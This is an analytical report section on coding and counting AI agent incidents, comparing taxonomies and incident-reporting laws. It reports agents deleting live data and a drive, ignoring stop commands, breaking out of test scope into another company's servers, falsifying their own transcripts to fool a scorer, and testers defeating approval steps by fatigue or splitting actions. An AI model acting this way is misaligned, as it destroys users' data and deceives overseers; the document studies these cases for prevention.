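The incidents and experiments discussed so far are unusually well documented, and many became known because they were strange or serious. They can show that a distinction between categories sometimes fails, but not how often. Two studies from autumn 2026 cover far more incidents in less detail. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents by how the interaction between people and AI agents broke down, and Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry, which has 487 records. Neither study applied Hoffmann's six mechanisms, so both provide only indirect evidence about those mechanisms.

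### Selecting and coding 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues drew on the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, a similar collection of incidents and controversies. Together, the two held 3,754 records on 17 June 2026. They collected incidents that involved any of 98 products they had identified as agents, that the repositories had tagged "agentic", or that had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates.

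They then checked each candidate against its news reports and excluded 255. In 135 cases the system was not an agent, in 52 it had not caused an actual failure or harm, and in 68 the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. Two researchers independently screened 50 candidates, and the kappa for their agreement was 0.85.

In a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over, the researchers found 23 that belonged in the study. If that proportion holds for all such records, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, and the 695 are roughly three quarters of the eligible total.

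To develop the categories, two researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped the descriptions and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They ended up with 12 failure modes, and an incident can have several. They also coded autonomy as low if a person took part in each contribution the system made, and high if the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or observed.

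The two researchers independently coded 139 incidents with the finished scheme. Kappa was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the modes, which is good agreement on many more cases than the 15 traces behind MAST's figure. Behavioural drift had the lowest value and was also hard to pin down in the vending tests.

### Twelve modes at two levels of autonomy

Of the 695 incidents, 453 involved low and 242 involved high autonomy. The modes fall into three stages: during the interaction, once something is wrong, and over time.

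| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance of information | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | 6 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 |
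| | No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 |

Every failure mode occurred at both levels. Wang and colleagues conclude that the taxonomy does not need replacing as agents become more autonomous, because autonomy changes the form each failure takes but not its category.

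"No effective repair," for example, took different forms at low and high autonomy. At low autonomy, Microsoft Copilot falsely said a German journalist had committed crimes he had reported on. The false result disappeared for three days, then came back. At high autonomy, a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear one project's cache, and it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. Copilot's operator could still have corrected the false statement, but Antigravity had destroyed the data needed for a repair.

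In "intervention or handoff failure", someone tries to stop the system and fails. Users of the companion chatbot Replika rejected its sexual advances, and it continued or became more insistent. An OpenClaw agent began bulk-deleting a Meta alignment director's e-mail and ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone. Replika users could at least close the app, but the e-mail agent kept running until the director reached her computer and ended the process. By then, more than 200 messages were gone.

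Hoffmann's "AI failure" category would also cover all four incidents. A coder can therefore apply one category at both levels of autonomy and still learn little about how to prevent the next case.

### Why presence at both levels is weak evidence

The researchers wrote their modes while looking at incidents with both high and lower autonomy. If the 200 incidents they started with had the same proportions as the whole collection, about 70 involved high autonomy. When one of those did not fit the draft modes, the researchers could revise the modes until it did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the presence of all modes at both levels "a property of the taxonomy rather than a claim about agents".

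The 23 incidents that the search had missed and those outside the initial 200 provide some independent support, since none needed a new mode. But they show only that categories built from a mixture of incidents fit more of the same mixture. They don't show whether categories built from older incidents fit newer ones.

A stronger test would derive the categories from low-autonomy incidents alone, then have independent coders apply them unchanged to high-autonomy incidents. The categories would be shown to fit poorly if some incidents matched none of them or if the coders agreed less than before. Wang and colleagues do not report kappa separately for the two levels of autonomy, so it is unknown whether high-autonomy incidents were harder to code.

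Categories can also remain in use because they are broad. "Boundary violation", the largest mode, covers any case in which the system goes beyond what the user asked. A student asked the image tool Playground AI to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Hoffmann would put the portrait under AI failure because of the bias. A developer would have to change the image model to prevent the portrait incident, but could have prevented the egg purchase by adding a confirmation step.

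Two of the modes are rare at one of the autonomy levels. "No timely intervention" applies to 22% of the high-autonomy incidents but only 1% of the others, and the classification of those six cases as low-autonomy is debatable. In one, Apple Intelligence condensed news alerts into a notification that a darts player had won a championship whose final had not yet been played. Nobody could check the summary before it appeared, so it is doubtful that a person took part in each contribution. If a few such cases were reclassified as high-autonomy, this mode would occur almost entirely at that level.

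Wang and colleagues' low-autonomy group contains companion chatbots, voice assistants and image generators, most of which would not count as agents under a narrower definition. This makes the comparison more useful here, because the group resembles the older AI incidents. However, the incidents date from 2016 to 2026 and most high-autonomy cases are recent, so some of the differences between the groups may come from newer products or changed press coverage.

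One result counts against the idea that categories generally blur as agents become more autonomous. The counts in the table average 1.67 modes per low-autonomy incident and 1.60 per high-autonomy incident. If autonomy made these modes harder to separate, the second figure should be higher. However, news reports on agents may include fewer details.

None of this tests the six older mechanisms. The modes describe what people could know, stop or undo, but not who intended harm. "No timely intervention" includes both the PocketOS deletion, which no attacker caused, and a case in which someone tricked a financial company's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. Hoffmann would class the first as an AI failure and the second as an attack. The study also excludes failures that occur entirely between agents, and it has no incident in which agents acted for parties with conflicting interests,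 the situation Wang and colleagues consider most likely to need a new mode.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of sources, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record has at least one source that they retrieved and a supporting word-for-word quotation.

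The registry separates harm that happened to a real party, which it calls realised harm, from a demonstration that harm was possible. It also records how each event became public:

| Disclosure route | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild: an observed attack or attempt | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure: no adversary supplied the trigger | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
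| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Another field describes the AI system's causal role. The agent itself acted in 380 records, the AI was the target in 69, and a person acted on its output in 36. In the remaining two, someone only elicited a response from the system.

The 92 safety failures are no-adversary failures, the field's term for harmful actions that no attacker or malicious user triggered. Kumar and colleagues compare them with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents that all involve prompt injection, so an agent could pass every test and still delete a live database, as Replit's did.

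The registry also includes physical machines that do not use generative AI. Its detailed counts imply that 44 of the 92 failures involve such machines and that in another ten the agent did not itself act. This leaves 38 no-adversary failures by agents built on generative AI, 34 of them with realised harm. The high proportion of harm is unsurprising because near misses, such as an agent almost deleting a database, rarely make the news.

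All of these failures belong on the unintentional side of the older decision tree. The registry does not divide them further into AI failure, failure of human oversight and integration harm, the division that caused the most trouble with the deleted databases. Its sources seldom give enough detail to do so. In 390 of the 487 records, they do not show whether a safeguard held, and the registry lists the agent's access to tools as unknown in every record. A coder working from public reports could therefore rarely label permissions and approvals separately.

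"Safety failure" is also an odd value for a field about disclosure, because it means there was no attacker, while the other values describe how the event came to light. If a researcher showed that an agent deletes files without being attacked, the record could fit two of the four values.

### Disputed roles and overlapping codes

Kumar and colleagues marked the causal role as debatable in 113 records, nearly a quarter of the registry. Their figures imply that it was debatable in 17% of the records in which they decided that the agent acted (65 of 380), but in 45% of the others (48 of 107).

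Part of the reason is probably that the registry allows only one role per record. An assistant that follows a hidden instruction in an e-mail is both the target of an attack and the system that carries out the harmful action. A coder who fully understands such an event can still hesitate between the two labels.

The doubt moderately affects the totals. Among the records in which the agent acted, 33% involve realised harm, but this share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%, depending on how the debatable records are assigned.

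Agreement about the agent's role was also weaker in a third collection. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, had two language models from different companies independently label 253 agent incidents. Kappa was 0.88 for the type of adversary but 0.65 for whether a decision by the agent had caused the harm. Another model relabelled 72 of the incidents without seeing the earlier labels, and its answer about whether there was an attacker matched in 66. Kappa was only 0.68 because most of these incidents had no attacker, so two coders would often agree by chance. On balance, coders seem to find it easier to judge whether somebody attacked than what the agent contributed.

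The registry also assigns codes from OWASP's list of ten agent risks. Of the 451 records within the list's scope, 350 have more than one code, and the average is 2.14 codes per record. This may largely reflect the scheme's design rather than a failure to separate categories, because the codes describe overlapping parts of an event and Kumar and colleagues intended them to be non-exclusive. For example, an e-mail that redirects an assistant could receive one code for the hijacked goal, another for the unsafe use of a legitimate tool and a third for the abused access rights. All three would be correct, and each would suggest a different fix.

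Automatic rules also produced many of the codes. In 175 records they supplied all of them, and in others they added codes to those a person had chosen. The average of 2.14 therefore partly reflects how readily the rules assign codes. To find out whether the codes really overlap, researchers would need to have independent coders label the same records and check whether the coders disagree about which codes apply.

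*The CASE Framework* (2026) gives a smaller example, closer to the older categories. It assigns 52 of its 62 agent failures mainly to one layer of its scheme, and 36 of those 52 also implicate a supervisory mechanism. This resembles the overlap between AI failure and failure of human oversight in the database cases, but the scheme has coders record secondary causes, which makes such overlap more likely.

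### Review by colleagues at a security company

One curator made or settled the registry's initial labels. A second person then checked all 487 records with those labels visible. Such a review catches omissions and obvious mistakes, but it does not measure agreement, because seeing the existing labels can anchor the reviewer's judgment, as Hoffmann describes. Kumar and colleagues therefore report no kappa. Wang and colleagues' study is stronger in this respect because its two coders worked independently on the same 139 incidents.

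The registry's authors also have a commercial interest. They work for Anaconda, a software company that announced in August 2026 that it had bought Enkrypt AI, which sells security products for AI agents (Anaconda, 2026). The paper appeared the following month. A seller of such products benefits from a long and alarming list of incidents, and this interest could affect which events the curators look for and how they label them. The authors disclose the conflict, and the quotations let outsiders check individual records. They had also planned a process for requesting corrections that would be independent of their employer, but it was not yet working when they froze the data.

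The registry's website is less careful than the paper about what the data can show. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) suggests that its data turns a claim such as "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents" into "a query, not an opinion", but the paper rules out using the counts of OWASP codes to estimate how common a mechanism is. The website does correctly warn that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked."

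### Why the counts are not failure rates

A failure rate needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents attempted. Neither study has one, and the numerator is incomplete too. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three quantities, which in simplified form multiply:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

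Suppose coding agents carry out 10 million tasks and cause harm in one of every 100,000, while browser agents carry out 1 million tasks and cause harm in one of every 10,000. Each group causes 100 harms. If a database records a fifth of the coding harms and a twentieth of the browser harms, it will contain 20 coding incidents and five browser incidents. Coding agents will then look like the bigger problem, even though browser agents are ten times as likely to cause harm on a given task.

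Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass to reach a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If 70% of cases pass each filter, only about 12% reach the database. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests show how a case can fail the first filter, since at least two victims had not noticed them.

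The later filters are also selective. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) report in *From Incidents to Insights* that people submit only a very small fraction of the AI incidents in the media to the AI Incident Database, and that almost all the reports are in English. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) add in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that their two source databases define an incident as a single event, which helps explain why gradual harm is missing. Only 154 of Wang and colleagues' 1,142 mode labels fall in the "over time" stage, possibly because the repositories were set up to collect other kinds of incident.

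The Agent Incident Registry is biased towards prolific security researchers. Among its 336 records of generative systems in which the agent acted, 75 come from one website, embracethered.com, and none of those involves realised harm. Excluding them raises the share with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

Inclusion rules can change the results just as much. Wang, Alam and colleagues count 72 incidents in which agents caused harm in actual use, and 62 of these (86%) had no attacker. The comparable group in the registry is the 81 records with realised harm, of which 34 (42%) are no-adversary failures. One reason for the gap is that Wang, Alam and colleagues excluded incidents with a malicious owner, which removes much of what Hoffmann calls misuse. The registry includes these incidents. Neither percentage can therefore be taken as the share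 of agent harm that happens without an attacker.

Older kinds of incident have the same problem. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries and labels about half of them as intentional. Hoffmann found that most incidents in an earlier sample from the same database were unintentional. The database has since added many deepfake incidents, and the two studies used different rules for intent, so the difference is not evidence that people have become more malicious.

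In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) compared public reports of agent failures with users' own experience. They used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of agent failures in 163,487 Reddit posts and sorted them into 23 categories. They then asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered. The ranking of categories by frequency on Reddit was practically unrelated to the ranking by users' experience, with a correlation of 0.03. Exposure of private information made up 2.5% of the Reddit reports, almost twice the share of excessive flattery or apology. But only one of 14 users had experienced such an exposure, while 13 of 16 had experienced excessive flattery or apology.

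Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, which makes the ranking of experiences imprecise and would weaken any correlation. Participants also said only whether they had ever encountered a failure, not how often. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the most reported failures are the most common. Reports are better for showing which kinds of failure exist, which is how Mittal and colleagues used them.

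### The apparent link between autonomy and harm

The registry seems to show that more autonomous agents do more harm. Among generative systems in which the agent acted, the share of records with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. Grouping the registry's detailed counts by disclosure route shows where most of the increase comes from:

| Autonomy | All records with realised harm | In-the-wild events and safety failures | Disclosures and demonstrations |
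|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Almost all the records about assistants describe weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, which rarely involve realised harm. More than half of the records about fully autonomous agents describe events in actual use, which usually do involve realised harm. Among records disclosed by the same route, the differences between autonomy levels are small or rest on very few cases. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the share of records with realised harm in the full registry as if every autonomy level had the same mix of disclosure routes. The results were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise.

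This adjustment does not show that autonomy is harmless. The disclosure route is closely tied to the outcome, because a failure without an attacker usually becomes public only after it has done damage. If autonomous agents caused more accidents, their records would include more safety failures, and adjusting for the route would hide part of that effect. The autonomy label is also tied to the outcome, because coders base it on the most independent action shown in the event. An agent that destroys something without asking therefore gets a higher label partly because of what it did.

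To separate autonomy from these other factors, researchers would need to compare the same agent on the same task under different arrangements. Wang, Alam and colleagues come close to this. They rebuilt 96 reported incidents in simulation, mostly alongside a control version without the hazard blamed in the report. In their version of the Replit case, current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions where tests shared the production database, and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across all the simulations, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% without it.

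They also ran some simulations in which a user had to confirm the agent's actions, and in those the models caused no harm. This suggests that limiting autonomy can help, but the simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for, which made it more reliable than the reviewers in the British visa case.

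## Classification schemes and reporting laws applied to the same incidents

Some of the available alternatives to Hoffmann's six mechanisms describe what caused an event, and others list weaknesses that an attacker could use. Replacing the mechanisms would therefore not by itself settle what went wrong at Replit or Hugging Face. The choice of scheme also has legal consequences, because whether a company has to report an incident to a government can depend on a few words in a definition.

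### Four alternatives

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, extracted 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications. Broad causes such as "Diffusion of responsibility" did not fit into one system with narrow entries such as "Noisy Training Data", so they built two. The one for causes, usually called the MIT causal taxonomy, has three fields:

- **Entity** is whether a human or an AI system made the decision or took the action.
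- **Intent** is whether the result was an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing** is whether the risk occurs before or after the AI system is deployed.

Each field also has the value "other" for unclear cases. Slattery and colleagues used it for 31% of risks when coding intent and 20% when coding entity. They were coding risks described by other authors, not recorded incidents, but the figures show how often coders could not choose between even two values.

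Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan designed their framework for investigators. They borrow from accident research, where one aviation scheme sorts causes into organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions and unsafe acts. For agents, they divide system factors into training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and scaffolding (the software around the model). Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or action, and "cognitive" here describes visible flaws in behaviour without implying a human-like mind. If a factor fits two groups, the investigator should put it in the one that best helps to find a remedy.

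Microsoft wrote its taxonomy for people who test and defend agents. The first version appeared in April 2025. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* explains that it separates security failures from safety failures, and failures unique to agents from those already seen in other AI systems. After a year of attacking deployed agents in tests, the company added seven failure modes, which Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes:

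- supply chain compromise, in which a plug-in or tool description contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour;
- goal hijacking, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal;
- trust escalation between agents, in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions it does not have;
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen, for example with text too small for people to read;
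- contamination of a session, in which data planted early on biases later steps;
- abuse of plug-ins and of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools;
- disclosure of the agent's internal design, such as the conditions under which it asks for approval.

The first six involve an attacker, and the seventh matters mainly because it helps one.

OWASP's list of ten agentic risks, which Kumar and colleagues used in their registry, is also a security tool. It covers goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory or context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust, and rogue agents. A rogue agent is one that departs from its intended function or scope, so the list can include some incidents without an attacker.

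### Replit and Hugging Face recoded

The table applies each scheme to what is publicly known about the two incidents. Another coder could reasonably change several of the entries.

| Scheme | Replit deletion | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | AI failure, and failure of human oversight in the broadest sense | AI failure, failure of human oversight and integration harm |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | AI, intent depends on whose goal counts, mostly pre-deployment |
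| Ezell and colleagues | System: nothing enforced the freeze. Context: tests and live data shared a database. Cognitive: the agent acted against an instruction | System: training rewarded persistence and some shortcuts. Context: possibly unsolvable tasks, exposed credentials, other agents' messages. Cognitive: agents chose to leave the task's scope |
| Microsoft | Excessive agency, incorrect permissions and hallucination, all from the 2025 version | Excessive agency and insufficient isolation, both from the 2025 version |
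| OWASP | Tool misuse, possibly rogue agent | Rogue agents, and abuse of identity and privileges |

Someone using the MIT taxonomy can record that an AI system acted without first having to decide whether a person meant harm, a step that caused difficulty with the older decision tree. The taxonomy's definition of intent, however, refers to "a goal" without specifying whose. The agents expected to get into Hugging Face's servers and did so to find information about the scorer, which suggests the break-in was "intentional". But OpenAI's staff wanted a benchmark result and did not expect a break-in, which suggests it was unintentional.

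Timing is almost as hard to classify. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on a model that was already public. "Pre-deployment" therefore fits most of them, but it suggests that the system could not yet affect outsiders.

The Ezell framework is more useful for prevention because most of its entries describe something people could change. Its categories of cognitive error also distinguish acting by mistake from knowingly going beyond the assigned scope. The PocketOS agent's wrong guess was an error of understanding, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face despite noting that it was out of scope made an error of decision-making.

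None of the three groups in Ezell and colleagues' framework is specifically for supervision. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders saw agents communicating through an internal server and let the test continue. The aviation scheme has a level for this, called unsafe supervision. An investigator using Ezell and colleagues' framework could call it part of the context, but that would put a decision by the company's staff in the same group as web pages and faulty tools.

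Microsoft's additions to its taxonomy describe attacks precisely but are of little use for either incident. Goal hijacking requires adversarial instructions, and trust escalation requires a compromised agent. The agents on OpenAI's message board persuaded one another, and none had been compromised. Microsoft published the update a month before the break-in and expects to revise it again, so the gap is not surprising. The company also calls the taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". Its users are supposed to ask what could happen to their own systems rather than explain what happened to somebody else's. Sidhu and colleagues list this mismatch between risk categories and records of real incidents as an open problem in the field.

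Microsoft's testers got around human approval steps more consistently than any other safeguard. They wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into small steps, none of which clearly needed a review. An incident record that notes only that a person approved the action would leave this out. Investigators also need to know what the person saw, and Microsoft recommends generating the text shown to the approver from the agent's actual commands, not from the agent's own description of them.

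Unlike the misuse and harm by design categories in Hoffmann's scheme, none of the four alternatives directly identifies who can prevent a repeat. Ezell and colleagues' scheme comes closest, because system factors mostly concern developers and contextual factors often concern whoever set up the agent. But this is only a rough guide, since "system" in the Replit incident would include both Anthropic's model and Replit's software.

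### One category or several fields

Sidhu and colleagues ask whether categories can be mutually exclusive and cover every incident without becoming too coarse to be informative. This is probably difficult because "AI failure" is such a broad term.

Exclusive categories still have real advantages. Their shares add up to 100%, a reader understands them at once, and a coder has to decide what mattered most. The alternative is a set of independent fields, each of which asks about one fact:

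| Field | Replit | Hugging Face | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | One coding agent | About 700 agents | Actions with times, model versions and an identifier for each agent |
| Whose instruction did it follow? | Nobody had asked for the deletion | No person's, though some agents followed others | All prompts, material the agent read and messages between agents |
| What limit did it have before it? | A written code freeze | Only the supplied vulnerability was in scope | The model's full input and its written reasoning |
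| Which control failed or was absent? | The freeze failed, and separate databases were absent | Isolation failed, and staff let the test continue after an alert | Permissions, configuration changes, approvals, alerts and staff decisions |
| What harm resulted? | Temporary loss of live data | Stolen credentials, access to private data and the cost of repairs | The state of affected systems before and after, and accounts from victims |

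Categories can remain exclusive within a field. For example, a coder could record the source of the instruction as a principal, an outsider, another agent with no person behind it, or nobody. Researchers could also reconstruct most of the older labels. The authority test, for instance, would still separate misuse from attack, as long as the coder also records whether anyone intended harm.

MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which MIT's incident tracker applies to the AI Incident Database, rates 13 kinds of harm on five levels, and one incident can involve several kinds. The lowest level, "Negligible", also includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind, so coders need a separate value to distinguish a small loss from no known loss.

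More fields give coders more opportunities to disagree. If two coders agree on each of five fields 90% of the time, and their disagreements on different fields are unrelated, they will agree on the complete record only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). But readers can see which field the coders disagree about, whereas a disagreement over one broad label might concern the facts, the definition or which cause mattered most.

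The fields also do not record the order of events. The Hugging Face entries do not show that the internal alert came before the break-in, or that possibly unsolvable tasks made cheating more attractive. Long runs would still need a short timeline. The fields do not identify a responsible party either, so each control should have a second entry for who could change it. That would be Replit for the shared database, and OpenAI's responders and their managers for the decision to continue the test.

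Unknown facts are easier to handle. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template in which the reporter marks dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. They also describe an older taxonomy of technical causes that marks each label as "known" or "potential". Either method would let a coder record the reported deletion of an environment by Amazon's Kiro agent without treating the newspaper's account as settled.

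### Keeping categories comparable over time

Categories must stay useful as technology changes, but every revision makes older and newer counts harder to compare. In an example from Sidhu and colleagues, a taxonomy of technologies written before the transformer, the design behind current language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

Microsoft's revision shows the opposite problem. The company added goal hijacking because the first version did not sufficiently separate how an attacker compromises an agent from the attempt to redirect its goal. Suppose a database coded 40 incidents as agent compromise under the first version, and a year later coders using the second version find 25 cases of agent compromise and 15 of goal hijacking. The incidents may be the same kind as before, but a reader could conclude that compromise has fallen by more than a third and a new threat has appeared.

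Database editors could guard against this by storing the version of the scheme with every label and recoding a sample of old incidents under the new one. Recoding is only possible if they have kept the underlying facts. Fields such as who acted and on whose instructions should last longer than categories named after a particular protocol, because they don't depend on an agent's design. Even these fields may need new values, such as "another agent with no person behind it", which few coders in 2023 would have thought to include.

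### What investigators need to see

Most of the fields depend on evidence that news reports do not contain. Ezell and colleagues group it into three kinds:

- activity logs, which contain prompts, outside material, reasoning, actions, the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software, and times;
- system documentation and access, including change logs, the exact model version, settings such as the random seed, and in serious cases access to the model itself;
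- information about tools, such as what they allowed the agent to do, how it got access, what errors occurred and the tool's state before and after.

Public advisories on EchoLeak explain how the attack worked but not why Copilot followed the hidden command. Ezell and colleagues point out that Copilot may have misidentified the command as a user's request, or identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. Both possibilities fit the attack label, but each needs a different fix. Only the logs and the model's reasoning could help distinguish them.

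An agent's logs are not enough to judge a failure of oversight. Sidhu and colleagues also want organisations to preserve approvals, escalation procedures, changes to safeguards and records of accepted risks. At OpenAI, for example, the agents' transcripts could not reveal that the people in charge of incident response had failed to understand the importance of the message board that others had described.

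Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs so that any later alteration is detectable. This would not have exposed the false entries that OpenAI's agents put into their own transcripts, because those entries were false when they were written. To find them, investigators would need to compare the transcript with a log made by the server or tool the agent was using.

How long a company keeps its logs also matters. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected violation. If OpenAI had applied a 30-day limit to its internal tests, the records from around 26 May, when staff first noticed the message board, would have been deleted by the alert of 27 June. Some customers have agreements that require the provider to store nothing. Longer storage has a drawback, because the logs contain users'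 private data. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs for a fixed initial period, extend it when an investigation begins, and set longer periods for agents with access to sensitive tools such as payment accounts.

California, New York and Illinois all require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents. But *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that these states' laws do not specify which evidence the developer must preserve or what investigation should follow.

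*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a Justice Department memorandum of 3 December 2026. The memorandum directs federal prosecutors to evaluate whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did and of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around it. It also tells them to consider whether the company can justify an arrangement to store no data. The memorandum creates no new legal duty and does not require any particular method of record-keeping, but a company that cannot reconstruct an incident may find it harder to defend itself.

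### What triggers a duty to report

Sidhu and colleagues argue that having several taxonomies is not necessarily a problem, because they answer different questions and a database can use more than one. Conflicting legal definitions are a bigger problem because a legal definition determines who has to do what.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. Article 73 gives providers of high-risk systems two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. However, the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and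 August 2028. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report.

California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four events:

1. somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its learned parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
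4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not apply within an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour.

Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but its final version adopts California's definition.

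Governments use the OECD's definition as a reference, but it is not a law. It covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Unlike the EU's rule, it includes harm to property even when that harm is not serious.

This section applies these definitions to the Hugging Face break-in only to test their wording. Deciding whether OpenAI broke any law would first require settling jurisdiction and which models each law covers, and some of the duties had not yet begun in July 2026.

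| Definition | Clause that comes closest | What the text and known facts settle | What needs interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to property, or breach of fundamental-rights duties | There were no reported injuries and no irreversible disruption | Whether the repair costs were "serious", and whether access to private data breached such a duty |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Deceiving the developer | Loss of control alone is not enough without death or injury | Whether the false transcripts subverted monitoring and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |
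| OECD | Harm to property | Actual harm need not be serious | Whether rebuilding machines and replacing credentials counts as such harm |

SB 53's clause on loss of control sounds most like the break-in, but it does not apply because nobody was hurt. The clause on deception might apply. OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts to get past a scorer's check that OpenAI had never turned on, so a lawyer for the company could argue that the agents subverted nothing. A regulator could answer that the clause is about the techniques the model used, and that OpenAI was lucky the agents were wrong about the scorer.

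On a natural reading, the exception for evaluations would not cover ExploitGym, which was designed to elicit hacking, because the exception refers to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. The largest remaining obstacle is the requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the false entries that researchers found were small and obvious tests.

Under this reading, the duty to report would come from the false transcripts, not from the break-in at another company. If the reporting deadline ran from the discovery of the deception, it might have started weeks after OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the break-in.

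The Replit deletion would not trigger either state law, because it injured nobody and the laws target developers of frontier models, whereas Replit built a product on someone else's model. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's law on this point. They argue that thresholds based on training compute cannot account for agents, and that autonomy, tools and the place of use are better indicators of risk. They also want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, because the developer of an openly published model may never see what happens to it. Such a rule would cover Replit, but it would also cover a very large number of small companies, whose reports someone would have to review.

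### Control incidents and federal disclosure

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a definition that fits the Hugging Face case far better. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the term "control incident" for cases where an agent, through "significant uninstructed actions", oversteps the limits its operator has set on the task or weakens the measures that ensure human oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and the actions don't have to affect any outsider.

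The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or information is the target. The break-in was both, since OpenAI's agents were the source and Hugging Face's servers were the target. This distinction removes the confusion over the word "attack" in Hoffmann's scheme, where the AI system has to be the victim.

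The definition also covers events before the break-in. The agents' takeover of an internal server, which OpenAI found on 5 July, was already a control incident, although no other company was involved. The agencies advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. The practices did not exist when OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and it is impossible to know whether a stricter check would have found the agents' remaining route to the internet.

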